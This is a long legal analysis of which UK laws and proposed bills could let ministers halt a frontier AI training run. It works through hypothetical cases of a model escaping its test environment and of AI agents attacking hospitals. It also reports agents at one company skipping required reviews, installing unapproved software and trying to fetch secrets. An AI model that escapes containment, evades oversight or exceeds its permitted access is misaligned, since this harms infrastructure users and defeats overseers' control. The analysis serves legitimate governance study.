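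On those principles, an inspector could argue that a lab exposes the public to a risk if it trains a model that is trying to escape and could harm people. Stopping the run for that reason would be within the purpose of the Act. The argument would be strong in version B if the training was making the agents more capable, because patients could be injured when hospital systems fail. Disruption to payments alone would not count.

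Version A is harder if the only known danger is that the model can help with weapons, because a tribunal would ask whether the training itself created the risk. The lab could offer to secure the weights, which might be enough to lift the notice.

The lab could appeal to an employment tribunal, but the notice would stay in force in the meantime unless the tribunal suspended it. In a 2018 case about an oil platform, the Supreme Court held that a tribunal can consider evidence that was not available to the inspector. If later tests showed that the model had been harmless on day 41, the tribunal could cancel the notice.

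Ministers would have to persuade an inspector to act, because they cannot direct enforcement in a particular case. The inspector might work for a local council rather than the national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, because councils enforce the Act at many offices and warehouses. An inspector who relied entirely on what a minister said about the model would risk losing on appeal, so AISI would have to explain its tests well enough for the inspector to form an independent opinion.

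Section 15 of the Act also allows ministers to make regulations that prohibit an activity without a licence, which would suit planned control better than a sudden halt. In 1978 ministers used the Act to control genetic manipulation in laboratories, a technique that was only a few years old when Parliament passed the Act. Under the present rules, laboratories must notify the Health and Safety Executive before using genetically modified organisms, and must wait for its consent before the riskiest work.

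Ministers could try the same for frontier training runs, with a threshold based on computing power and a condition that the lab stop if tests showed a danger to life. The regulations would have to be about health and safety, so they could not cover a model whose only danger was fraud or theft of secrets. Ministers would have to consult the Health and Safety Executive before making the regulations, and either House could annul them. Drafting and consultation would probably take months, too long to affect the example run.

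## What do the new cyber security powers add?

The Cyber Bill would give ministers a more direct power over data centres than any of the older Acts do. Under Part 4, they could order an organisation "to do, or not to do" something because of a risk to national security, without waiting for an export, a takeover or an emergency. If the Bill becomes law, ministers might be able to use this power to stop the example run, depending on what had gone wrong.

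### Where the Bill stands in December 2026

The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025. MPs examined it line by line in February 2026 and finished with it on 16 June, and a House of Lords committee began work on it on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's official page for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The government tabled its AI clause on 19 October, shortly before the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes. The Bill then went back to the Commons, where MPs debated it in late November.

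The Bill was not yet an Act on 30 November, when Burnham was still promising to pass it with a further amendment. It does not seem to have received Royal Assent in the first days of December either. Both Houses must agree on the same text first.

Most of the new powers would probably not start at Royal Assent. One government amendment requires annual reports from the day a new power comes into force "for any purpose other than the purpose of making regulations". That wording only makes sense if ministers expect to write the regulations first and use the power later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the AI clause depends on secondary legislation and consultation with industry.

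Part 4 has changed a good deal since 2025. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister handling the Bill in the Lords, proposed many amendments, listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). Government amendments usually pass, so the Act will probably follow them closely, though some wording may differ.

### Does the Bill cover a data centre used only for training?

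The Bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (NIS Regulations), which make organisations protect the computers behind essential services and report serious incidents. They apply to energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital service providers. A minister told Parliament, "We regulate only where we must", in a second reading debate published by Westminster Brief.

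Clause 4 adds data centres, with Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervising them. It identifies them by their "rated IT load", roughly the power the building's computing equipment is designed to draw. The government set the threshold at 1 megawatt for a data centre that serves other organisations and 10 megawatts for one that a company runs only for itself. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, wanted Ofcom to be able to include smaller sites whose failure would harm the economy or daily life (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

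The thresholds depend on a site's size, not its use, so a data centre used only for training is covered if it is big enough. At 100 megawatts, the example data centre easily exceeds both thresholds, so it would be regulated even if it held no data for hospitals or banks. A company that had owned its building and chips for years would also be regulated, which closes the largest gap in the National Security and Investment Act.

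The duties fall on whoever operates the data centre. In the example run, that is the landlord, and the lab is its customer. If the lab ran the building for its own use, it would have the duties instead.

Those duties would not stop a training run, because they concern threats to the computers, not what the computers produce. An operator must manage risks to its systems and report significant incidents to the authorities, with a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. A data centre could meet all these requirements while a lab used it to train a model that helps with biological weapons.

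The government might still learn something useful from the reporting duty. The Bill's definition of a data centre incident includes one that "could have had" a significant impact, so an operator would probably have to report a model that broke out of its test environment and got into the building's systems, even if staff caught it before it did any damage. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative peer and former security minister, tabled an amendment to delete the words "could have had".

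Kidron and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones also tabled an amendment that would have added "an AI product or service" to the digital services the Bill covers, to find out whether the existing definition included AI models. That definition names online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. A lab that rents out computing power may therefore be regulated for that business, but a lab that only trains models for its own use would not be.

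### Who can receive a national security direction?

As introduced, Part 4 let the Secretary of State give a national security direction to a "regulated person", meaning an organisation covered by the NIS Regulations or similar rules made later. The example landlord would be a regulated person. Lloyd's amendments would also let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, give directions. They would let ministers add other organisations by regulation.

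Ministers could add an organisation only if it carries on an essential activity in the UK or provides goods or services without which such an activity "would be at risk of disruption". An activity is essential if the Secretary of State considers it essential to the economy or to the day-to-day functioning of society. A lab whose model answers calls for the ambulance service might well qualify, but a lab that has no British customers and is still training its first model would not, because nobody yet depends on it.

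A regulator might also bring a lab into the regime by designating it a "critical supplier" to a regulated organisation. Smith warns that this could happen to the developer of any model that an energy company or a data centre uses. Lord Ravensdale, a crossbench peer, tabled an amendment to prevent regulators from designating a supplier only because it serves one such organisation. In the example run, the lab is the landlord's customer rather than its supplier, so this route would depend on the lab's own customers.

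Both Houses must normally approve draft regulations before ministers can add organisations. In an urgent case, ministers could make the regulations immediately, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days (not counting long recesses) unless both Houses approved them. Ministers could therefore add the lab on day 41 of the example run and give it a direction the same day. A lapse would not affect "anything previously done" under the regulations, so the direction might survive.

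### The tests, and the two kinds of direction

The original power, in clause 43, covers a risk to national security from an actual or threatened "security compromise" of one of the organisation's own systems. Lloyd's rewrite defines the term very broadly. It includes unauthorised access to a system, exploitation of it, and anything that makes these possible, as well as anything that undermines the system's reliability or the confidentiality of its data.

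Lloyd also proposed "vendor-related directions" for risks from goods, services or facilities supplied by others. Parliament gave ministers a similar power over phone networks in 2021, to remove Huawei's equipment. The new power would cover essential services generally, and the supplier could be anywhere in the world. Ministers could use it without showing that anything had been compromised, as long as a risk to national security "arises or could arise" from an organisation's use of what it had bought.

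The minister must consider either kind of direction necessary and its requirements proportionate. This is a lower bar than for a final order under the National Security and Investment Act, where ministers must find a risk on the balance of probabilities. If the lab challenged a direction, a judge could still ask whether a less drastic one would have worked.

Lloyd's amendments list eight kinds of requirement that a vendor-related direction can impose. The list in clause 43 appears to be identical or nearly so.

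| A direction can require an organisation to | At the example data centre, the landlord might have to |
|---|---|
| Manage a system in a particular way | Change who can log in to the lab's machines |
| Reduce risks to an essential activity, or limit the effects | Separate the lab's machines from other customers' |
| Provide information | Hand over access logs and a list of saved copies on its storage |
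| Stop or restrict its use of goods, services or facilities | Stop using these chips for the lab's work |
| Not install goods or take up services | Add no more chips for the lab |
| Remove, disable or modify goods or facilities, or modify services | Switch off the lab's racks |
| Appoint a skilled person | Bring in a security engineer whom ministers have approved |
| Do something, or not do it, in the UK or elsewhere | Lock any backups it holds abroad |

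The list gives only examples, because a direction may "in particular" impose these requirements. An order to stop the training run would fit the fourth or sixth kind of requirement anyway. It is harder to say whether ministers could justify the order on the grounds the Bill allows.

A vendor-related direction can ban something immediately, but it must allow a reasonable time for anything the organisation has to do. An order to stop computing could therefore take effect within the hour, while an order to list every copy would need a deadline that staff could meet. Directions under Part 4 stay in force until ministers revoke them, whereas emergency regulations have a 30-day limit.

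### Secrecy, penalties and oversight

Before giving a vendor-related direction, ministers must consult the organisation and the supplier as far as is reasonably practicable, unless they think that would harm national security. They can order anyone they consult to keep the consultation secret, and can forbid the organisation to reveal that the direction exists. Any secrecy requirement must be necessary and proportionate.

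Ministers would normally have to publish a notice of each vendor-related direction, with a summary and reasons. They could leave out anything that would harm national security or unreasonably damage a company's business. They would also have to report to Parliament each year on how many directions they had given and to what kinds of service. If a direction involved a frontier lab, readers might easily guess which one from even a single entry under "data centres".

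Clause 55 covers laying clause 43 directions before Parliament. MPs on the Commons committee disagreed with the government about how much scrutiny Parliament would have, and the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer raised the issue again on a point of order two weeks later (Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026)).

Regulators would monitor whether organisations obeyed, so Ofcom might have to check whether a data centre had switched off a cluster. As introduced, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) gives them powers to gather information and inspect. If an organisation disobeys, ministers notify it of the breach, then decide whether to confirm their finding and impose a penalty. The original maximum was £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher,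 with daily penalties while a breach continues.

A penalty of 10% of turnover would be £1 billion for a lab with a turnover of £10 billion, twice the maximum under the National Security and Investment Act. For a landlord with a turnover of £300 million, it would be £30 million, a large penalty for helping a tenant finish a model. A company determined to finish the run might still gain time, because the penalty comes only at the end of the notification procedure.

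The House of Lords Constitution Committee recommended a right of appeal on the merits against these penalties. Clement-Jones tabled a clause that would have let the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court, hear appeals and replace the minister's decision with its own. Without such a clause, the organisation would have to rely on judicial review, in which judges rarely question ministers' judgment on national security.

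### Version A: a worrying test result

Under clause 43, the findings of the tests on the saved copy matter a great deal. If they show that the model gives real help with a biological weapon, that is a risk to national security, but it does not come from a security compromise, because the machines are working as the lab and the landlord intend.

Ministers' best argument would be that the weights could be stolen. The weights are data on the landlord's system, and a spy who copied them would compromise their confidentiality. If the intelligence agencies thought a foreign state was trying to steal them, ministers could certainly order better security. They might add that the lab must not make the weights more dangerous until the site was secure. I think a court could accept such a pause if the weaknesses were serious and would take weeks to fix. The lab would reply that it could disconnect its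 storage from the internet, post guards and continue training. If that was true, ministers would find it hard to show that a halt was necessary.

If a model exploits flaws in the cluster's software to try to get out of its test environment, it is gaining unauthorised access to a system, which counts as a compromise under the Bill. So does anything that "enables such access". The Bill does not specify that the intruder has to be human. According to Hansard, a minister told the Commons committee that the government could use directions regardless of who was causing the threat.

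Whether ministers could then stop the training, and not just the tests, may depend on how the lab trains. Early in a run, the model usually only predicts text, so it cannot act on anything. Later, labs often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks that may involve writing and running programs or using a web browser. During this stage, the unfinished model acts on the landlord's machines throughout, so stopping the run would remove the threat directly. In the text-prediction stage, ministers would have to explain why an order to stop testing saved copies was not enough.

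The vendor-related power doesn't need a compromise, so ministers might try to use it in response to the weapons result. They would add the lab to the list of organisations by urgent regulation, then argue that its use of facilities provided by "another person", the landlord, creates a risk to national security. Read literally, the power covers a lab training on rented chips, and the direction could forbid the lab to use them.

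This has the same weakness as treating the lab's lease as an acquisition, and others too. The power is meant for risky suppliers, and nobody would be worried about the landlord. The direction has to identify the supplier, which would look odd when the supplier had done nothing wrong. The lab must also provide something essential, and the cluster must be a system it uses in connection with that, or an associated system. Those conditions might be met if the lab trained new versions of a model that British hospitals already relied on. I expect a judge would say that ministers were using a power Parliament had created over suppliers to control a customer.

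### Version B: agents in hospitals and payment systems

In version B, most of the directions ministers would want to give have little to do with training. Ministers could tell hospitals to disconnect the systems under attack, or to stop using software the agents were exploiting. If the hospitals had bought the lab's model, a vendor-related direction could make them stop using it, wherever the lab was based. Payment system operators answer mainly to the Bank of England and the financial regulators, so ministers might have to extend the powers to them by regulation first.

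The example data centre could receive a direction if the agents were running on its machines. The landlord could then have to switch them off, or cut the lab's storage off from outside networks. The lab might claim it had authorised the agents to use its cluster, but presumably not to attack hospitals from it.

To stop the training as well, ministers would need the same evidence as for emergency regulations, mainly signs that the agents could reach the lab's saved copies. If the agents were running only on stolen copies in another country, a direction to an English landlord would not affect them, so ministers would struggle to show that it was necessary.

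Lloyd's amendments would make the purpose rule easier to apply to clause 43, because they state that a direction must be given "with a view to eliminating, reducing or mitigating the risk" that justified it. A direction would be open to legal challenge if the minister was really worried about the next model and mentioned the compromised servers only to get the order past a judge. A minister with evidence that the run was contributing to the attack would have a clearer case than under any Act now in force, because they would be using a cyber security power to stop a cyberattack.

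A direction could also stay in force after the immediate danger had passed. However, ministers would have to keep it under review, and the lab could ask a court to intervene if the reason for it no longer existed.

Another part of Lloyd's rewrite might matter more for future runs. Ministers could set up a scheme that makes listed organisations refer certain transactions to them before going ahead. The scheme could define these transactions by value or supplier, for example. If it covered very large chip purchases, ministers would hear of new frontier data centres early. But the scheme exists to help them decide on vendor-related directions, so they would have to be looking for risks in the chips or their supplier, and a lab renting American chips from a British company might raise none.

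### From the October speech to the AI clause

In February 2026 the government opposed any specific mention of AI in the Bill. An MP had proposed adding AI to the rules on reporting incidents, and the minister asked him to withdraw the amendment. The minister said that singling out one source of risk would give it undue priority, and that the Bill was "technology-agnostic" (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*).

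By the autumn, agents from several labs had got out of their test environments. In his Imperial College speech on 12 October, Narayan said the government would amend the Bill to help protect organisations from AI-powered attacks and "loss-of-control" risks. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying this included "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses" and making sure that someone could properly review serious AI incidents.

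Much of the rest of the speech was about the government's own computers. Narayan said that a central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. He said that he and two other ministers would lead the use of frontier models to find more. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work on ways to contain incidents involving autonomous agents. AISI resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after a period in which the Trump administration had blocked foreign testers.

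The plans were still vague. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) summarises the accompanying press release as a promise to explore strengthening parts of the Bill and to work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and operators. The government tabled its clause a week later.

### What does the AI clause allow?

Published descriptions of the clause appear to conflict. Smith, writing on 24 October, says that it would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with penalties for those who refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for LBC after the Commons debate in November, describes a much narrower power to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Telecompaper reports that the purpose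 is to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

Miller and Smith may both be right, because Miller is describing when the government can act and Smith is describing what it can then do. An investigator who wants to know why an agent attacked a hospital may well need to test the model and inspect the lab, which may well be in California. On that reading, the powers are broad once an incident has happened, but without one they don't allow officials to go into a lab and test whatever it is training.

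I think that reading is the most likely, because Miller quotes the clause's own words for the trigger and the reading matches the stated purpose. It isn't certain, because much will depend on the regulations that follow. Smith's worry would be justified if they defined an incident loosely or let officials demand tests as a precaution. Neither account mentions a power to stop a model from being trained. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* reports that the government had rejected Clement-Jones's separate "kill switch" amendment.

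In version B, the clause could be quite valuable once the regulations were in force. Emergency regulations, a direction and a final order under the investment Act all need evidence, and ministers might not know at first which model the agents were built on. A power to demand logs and test results from a lab could let them link an attack on a hospital to a particular training run. The government would then have to use another power to stop the run.

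### Too broad, or too weak?

Smith objects partly to the procedure. The government introduced the clause at the last substantial stage in the Lords, and she expected a single Monday to be the only real chance to examine it. Her complaint is fair, because MPs had spent February going through a Bill that deliberately left AI out and did not debate the clause until November, as part of a package of changes from the Lords. When Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her, according to Miller.

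She also objects that the clause could cause Britain to lose access to foreign models. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because Britain had no AI Act in the period they cover, so something other than a British law on frontier models must have caused the delays, such as data protection rules or a company's own plans. But a lab that already hesitates to release a model in Britain might hesitate longer if release exposed it to inspections.

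The security industry was divided before anyone had seen the clause. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks praised the focus on incident reporting but warned against "heavy-handed regulation", while Richard Wainwright of Okta wanted kill switches considered for the Bill. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, said that compulsory reporting would work only if companies monitored their agents. He pointed out that it had taken months to detect and disclose an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal (Infosecurity Magazine).

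Miller thinks the clause does too little. At his company, HelmGuard, staff monitoring their own AI agents found them changing colleagues' code, skipping compulsory reviews and installing unapproved software. One agent tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. None of this caused an incident, so the clause would not apply. A company that never supervised its agents could also say that it had not lost oversight, because it never had any. Miller wants every business that uses an AI agent to have a duty to know what the agent did. His company would presumably benefit from such a duty, but his examples are the kind of evidence a law on AI incidents ought to collect.

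His objection applies to version A of the example run, in which the model tried to get out of a test, failed and harmed nobody. The operator might have to report the attempt if it reached the building's systems, but Miller says reporting of near misses involving AI agents is voluntary at best. A lab could therefore see its model try to escape on day 40, tell no one and keep training, whether a minister had mentioned Narayan's near misses in a speech a week earlier or a year earlier.

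## What shutdown powers have been proposed, and how have ministers answered?

The government's AI clause is mainly for investigating incidents. Some MPs and peers had already asked for a stronger, standing power to shut down a data centre or an AI system as a last resort in a crisis, which the press called a "kill switch". Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to add one to the Cyber Bill in June 2026, and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tried again in September. That month Sobel introduced a separate bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Of these proposals, only the separate bill would clearly let a minister stop the example run because of a test result, and it has almost no chance of becoming law.

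### What counts as an emergency under new clause 12

Sobel worked on his amendment to the Cyber Bill, new clause 12, with the campaign group ControlAI, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists 11 other MPs as sponsors: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

The clause would not have created the power by itself. Regulations "may" give the Secretary of State last-resort powers, so a minister who disliked the idea could simply never make the regulations. If ministers did make them, they could order a shutdown when they had reasonable grounds to believe three things:

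1. There is a security or operational compromise of a relevant system, broadly one that an essential service relies on.
2. An AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" caused the compromise or contributed to it.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if it has a "reasonable likelihood" of leading to large-scale disruption of essential services, severe and large-scale harm to human life, or significant damage to the country's security, defence or intelligence capabilities. The last of these grounds is wider than the security ground in the Civil Contingencies Act, which requires war or terrorism. If an AI system stole the intelligence agencies' secrets, ministers might be able to use new clause 12 even though they could not make emergency regulations.

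### Why it might miss a model in training

The second condition is hard to apply to a training run. The clause defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to providers and operators of essential services. In version A of the example run, the model is 40 days old and only the lab's engineers can use it. If it broke out of its test environment and into the landlord's systems, that would be a compromise, but the lab would not have made the model available to anyone else. Ministers could point out that the landlord runs an essential service, but the landlord only houses the machines and cannot use the model.

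Version B depends on how the agents got into the hospitals. If the lab had sold them to British customers, the condition would be met. If they had escaped from an internal test, nobody would have "made them available" to the hospitals they were attacking. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from a test inside OpenAI. On a literal reading, the clause would not have covered them even if they had then shut down the NHS. A judge might interpret the words more broadly to avoid that result, but Sobel could have prevented the problem by including systems under development in the definition.

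If a released model had caused an emergency, ministers might be able to use the clause to stop a training run indirectly. It lets them shut down "data centres" without requiring that the data centre be running the harmful system. They would still need a good reason to choose the site of the training run, such as evidence that the agents were using its storage. They might also have to close the whole building, because the alternative power to shut down an AI system covers only systems "used or deployed", which may exclude a model still in training.

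Other parts of the clause do cover training, as operators would have duties if their data centres were used for the "training, deployment or operation" of AI. Sobel told MPs on 16 June that some data centres specialise in computing for AI development, and that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them (UK Parliament). The trigger may be narrow because of the choice of bill. MPs can only amend a bill within its subject, which for the Cyber Bill is network security, so Sobel needed to tie his power to a compromised network.

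### Equipment, drills and a conditional restart

The duties on operators may be the most useful part of the clause. Regulations would have to cover regular exercises, the equipment needed for a shutdown and a secure line for the minister's orders. At the example data centre, the landlord might have to install switches that cut the lab's racks off from both the grid and the backup generators while other customers' machines keep running. Staff would practise using them, so officials arriving on day 41 would not have to rely on an engineer who had never seen the building.

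Attackers can also use an off switch. In the same debate, the chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy told MPs that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Under Sobel's clause, the minister would normally send an order and the operator would carry it out, so the government would not need its own remote switch. But orders sent over the secure line would have to be very hard to forge, because a fake order to a large data centre could cause the kind of disruption the clause is meant to prevent.

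The operator could not restart until it had reported the incident and taken measures to prevent another. The clause sets no time limit on a halt, whereas emergency regulations expire after 30 days. Within seven days of an order, ministers would have to give Parliament a report with their reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House, but neither House would have to approve the order.

The enforcement provisions are less well drafted. It would be an offence to break the rules on equipment, communications, exercises and restarts, but the clause does not expressly make it an offence to disobey a shutdown order. Ministers could probably fix this by writing a duty to obey into the regulations. If they reasonably believed that an operator was committing an offence or might be about to, they could themselves close the premises or turn off the systems. Read literally, this power would cover a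 data centre that had skipped a drill, even without an emergency. A court would probably not allow ministers to use a missed drill as a pretext for stopping a training run.

The High Court would have a larger role than in ordinary judicial review, as it could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones and order compensation. However, the clause provides this right to go to court only when ministers have closed the premises or switched off systems themselves. An operator that obeyed an order promptly would have to rely on judicial review and would have no right to compensation under the clause, so it might do better to wait for officials to shut it down. The lab's position is also unclear, because officials would have to tell the "operator or provider" about the right to go to court, and the clause doesn't define a provider.

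ControlAI says the clause could have put the first definition of superintelligence into law. The definition appears in a list of topics for a report that ministers would have to give Parliament every six months, and no power or duty to shut anything down depends on it.

### What happened to the two amendments

New clause 12 did not get into the Bill. It had cross-party support from a dozen MPs, but the government had a comfortable majority, so the clause needed ministers' backing to pass. MPs voted on three amendments that day. A proposal for a strategy on reliance on foreign technology lost by 255 votes to 77, according to the website of the MP Valerie Vaz.

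Clement-Jones described his version as a "vital safety net" that ministers would use only as a last resort. He told the BBC, as reported in TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, that he wanted to halt a runaway system "before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". That sounds more preventive than Sobel's clause, which requires a compromise to have happened already. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he also wanted the government to be able to shut down data centres in response to a national security threat. That power might have covered version A if a dangerous test result counted as a threat, but a model that was still in training and had not escaped would be hard to call a runaway.

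The government rejected this amendment too. The Lords examined the Bill in Grand Committee, where peers do not vote and a single objection blocks a change. Clement-Jones also proposed a clause headed "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers" (UK Parliament). The heading suggests he wanted to give AISI legal powers it could use before a crisis, which it still lacks. The government instead tabled its own AI clause in October.

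### The bill to ban superintelligence

In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 8 September, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted.

ControlAI's text of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ in places from the version Sobel introduced, defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage UK security because it is able to neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare machines with human intelligence, so a model could be better than every human mathematician without qualifying.

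Nobody could safely test a finished system for that ability, so most of the bill deals with earlier warning signs, which it calls "precursors". There are three kinds:

- Resources are things a developer needs in quantity. Ministers would have to list computing power as one.
- Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. Ministers would have to list hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, where the system can do these independently.
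- Accelerants are goals that would make superintelligence much easier to reach. Ministers would have to list the automation of AI research.

Developing a superintelligence, or recklessly risking its development, would be a crime punishable by up to life in prison. So would work intended to materially improve a precursor skill. If training did improve one, a court would presume there had been a substantial risk. Prosecutors would still have to show the lab had failed to consider the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. The court would have to take account of any test results the lab had ignored. Each day of continued training would be a separate offence.

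The draft would make automating AI research a crime in itself. This covers the danger AISI's directors described to Burnham, of AI systems building their successors without human involvement. But a lab could comply by having a person approve the goals and methods before each important stage, and the draft does not specify how carefully that person must review them.

Computing power would be monitored rather than capped. A designated provider, such as the example landlord, would have to keep a register of its customers, how much computing they received and, as far as it knew, what it was for. Ministers could ask for the register at any time, which would give them a list to start from if they had to trace a rogue agent to a building.

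### Could the bill stop the example run?

Inspectors could enter the data centre and test the model without letting the lab watch. Ministers could delegate the inspection to AISI, and would then have two ways to order the lab to stop. The table compares these with new clause 12.

| | New clause 12: shutdown order | Superintelligence bill: suspension notice | Superintelligence bill: emergency direction |
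|---|---|---|---|
| What ministers must reasonably believe | An AI system in use has contributed to a compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | Someone has broken the law or is likely to, and carrying on creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence | A precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that threatens UK security |
| Who would receive it | Presumably the data centre operator | Anyone breaking the law or likely to | The developer or operator of the AI system |
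| How long it lasts | No limit in the clause | The period in the notice, with no maximum | Up to six months, renewable |
| Version A | Probably not available | Available if the training is likely to be an offence | Available if the tests show one of the listed skills |

The emergency direction fits version A better than any law now in force. If the saved copy had tried to hack its way out, ministers could give the lab a direction on day 41, without waiting for harm or proving a breach. A model that helps with weapons is slightly harder to cover, because the skill must be independent. A model that designed a pathogen and told a novice what to do at each step would count, since it is no less independent when a person only carries out its instructions, but a model that answered an expert's questions might not.

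Ministers would have to consider whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. To renew the direction after six months, they would have to review it and give Parliament their reasons. They could also issue a preservation notice to stop the lab deleting or altering its saved copies. Disobeying any of these orders could lead to two years in prison.

The bill would reach further abroad than emergency regulations probably could. A Californian parent company that directed a training run in England would be treated as acting in the UK. A run in Iowa could also count as a UK activity if a "substantial part" of its technical or organisational steps took place in the UK, so Google DeepMind's researchers in London could be committing an offence even if the chips were in the United States. The American parent could still avoid this by moving the work to its own staff.

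### Too much of a ban?

The bill is weak as legislation because it would probably outlaw almost all frontier training in Britain, including work that few people would consider dangerous. Finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing it, so a model that gets better at programming will usually get better at hacking. An expert would only have to see a "meaningful increase" in hacking skill for the improvement to be material. Ministers would have to make developers take precautions against such improvements, including filtering the training data and avoiding rewards for the listed skills. Those precautions would have to be proportionate, but it is hard to see how a lab could take them all and still train a good coding model.

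The ban would be a particular problem for security companies because it has no general exception for defence, and a lab could not defend itself by saying that it intended its work to be beneficial. The ban also applies to the Crown, so officials who trained a model to find weaknesses in government computers would risk prosecution.

After a conviction, the court would also have to confiscate the equipment and models relevant to the offence, including weights and every backup, and destroy them unless investigators needed them. This would deal with saved copies far more thoroughly than emergency regulations could. But there is no exception for innocent owners, so a court might have to scrap hundreds of millions of pounds' worth of chips belonging to an innocent landlord. The landlord would have a strong claim that this breached its property rights under the European Convention on Human Rights.

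The text still has mistakes that a government drafter would have caught. For example, the penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection. These mistakes would be easy to correct if the bill made progress.

### A private member's bill

Sobel's proposal is a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by an MP who is not a minister. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that, on the day the bill was introduced, the government said it would not support the ban but was "exploring" narrower measures aimed at national security risks.

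The bill was listed for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on Friday 13 November. It is unclear whether MPs reached it. Many private members' bills are listed for the same Fridays, and those far down the list usually get no debate. If a bill comes up after the time for debate has run out, one MP can block it by shouting "object". A Commons debate on banning superintelligence would presumably have been reported, and none seems to have been.

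Sobel seems to have seen the bill partly as a way to apply pressure, writing in PoliticsHome that it would compel the government to "reckon with the threats on our doorstep" and that Britain should put AI safety on the agenda of its G20 presidency. The "Manchester Compact", which Burnham announced at the end of November, puts AI safety on that agenda but does not include a ban.

### Ministers' answers

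In December 2025 Narayan told Parliament that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence, but that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously". Ministers nonetheless oppose a kill switch because they say a shutdown in the UK would not stop development elsewhere, and that cyber security rules should be neutral between technologies. They made these arguments in Parliament and in a Cabinet Office statement of 11 September.

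The first argument is strong against a general ban, because most frontier training happens abroad and a lab could move there with its saved copy of the model. ControlAI's text partly allows for this by also requiring the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide treaty and hold ministerial meetings on the subject twice a year.

That argument is much weaker against an emergency power over data centres in Britain. If AI agents were attacking hospitals from a data centre in Essex, shutting it down would help patients whatever happened at data centres in Iowa. Ministers also want foreign labs to train models in the AI Growth Zones, so they can hardly assume that no dangerous training run will take place in Britain. Burnham's first guardrail for the G20 is that people should be able to step in when an AI system goes wrong, so other leaders might reasonably ask him which British law allows that.

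Another limitation, raised by ITPro, is that British firms rely heavily on foreign technology. A British off switch would not reach the American data centres that serve them, and the US government has an off switch of its own. During the June debate, Chi Onwurah reminded MPs that the US government had just withdrawn foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

Technology-neutral rules make sense for most cyber security, because a hospital needs to recover from an attack whether a person or a program carried it out. Ministers can already argue that the national security directions in the Cyber Bill cover both. But these rules work only once there is a threat to a network. A test result showing that a model can help to make a pathogen is not a cyber security problem, so a neutral cyber law would not cover it. The government also weakened its own argument for neutrality in October, when it added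 a clause to the Bill about loss of control of AI agents. Ministers now accept that AI can need its own rules in this Bill, at least for investigating incidents.

### Do ministers already have the power?

Clement-Jones argued that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown". That is correct for ordinary law, under which no minister can now give a data centre a binding order to switch off a training run because the model is dangerous. The investment Act and health and safety notices might stop a run in some cases, but only after a dispute about what those laws are for.

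Clement-Jones's claim is too strong if it includes the Civil Contingencies Act. In version B, with hospitals under attack, ministers would have a clear enough power to make emergency regulations that let them order a shutdown. They might have to defend the link between the training and the attack, but they would have to do that under new clause 12 as well. The claim is closer to the truth in version A, because lawyers could disagree about whether an emergency was "about to occur".

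Sobel's new clause 12, the kill switch, would not have settled that disagreement in ministers' favour. It requires an actual compromise, whereas emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 can deal with a threat before anything has happened. Ministers might therefore be able to act earlier against a model still in training under the 2004 Act than under the clause.

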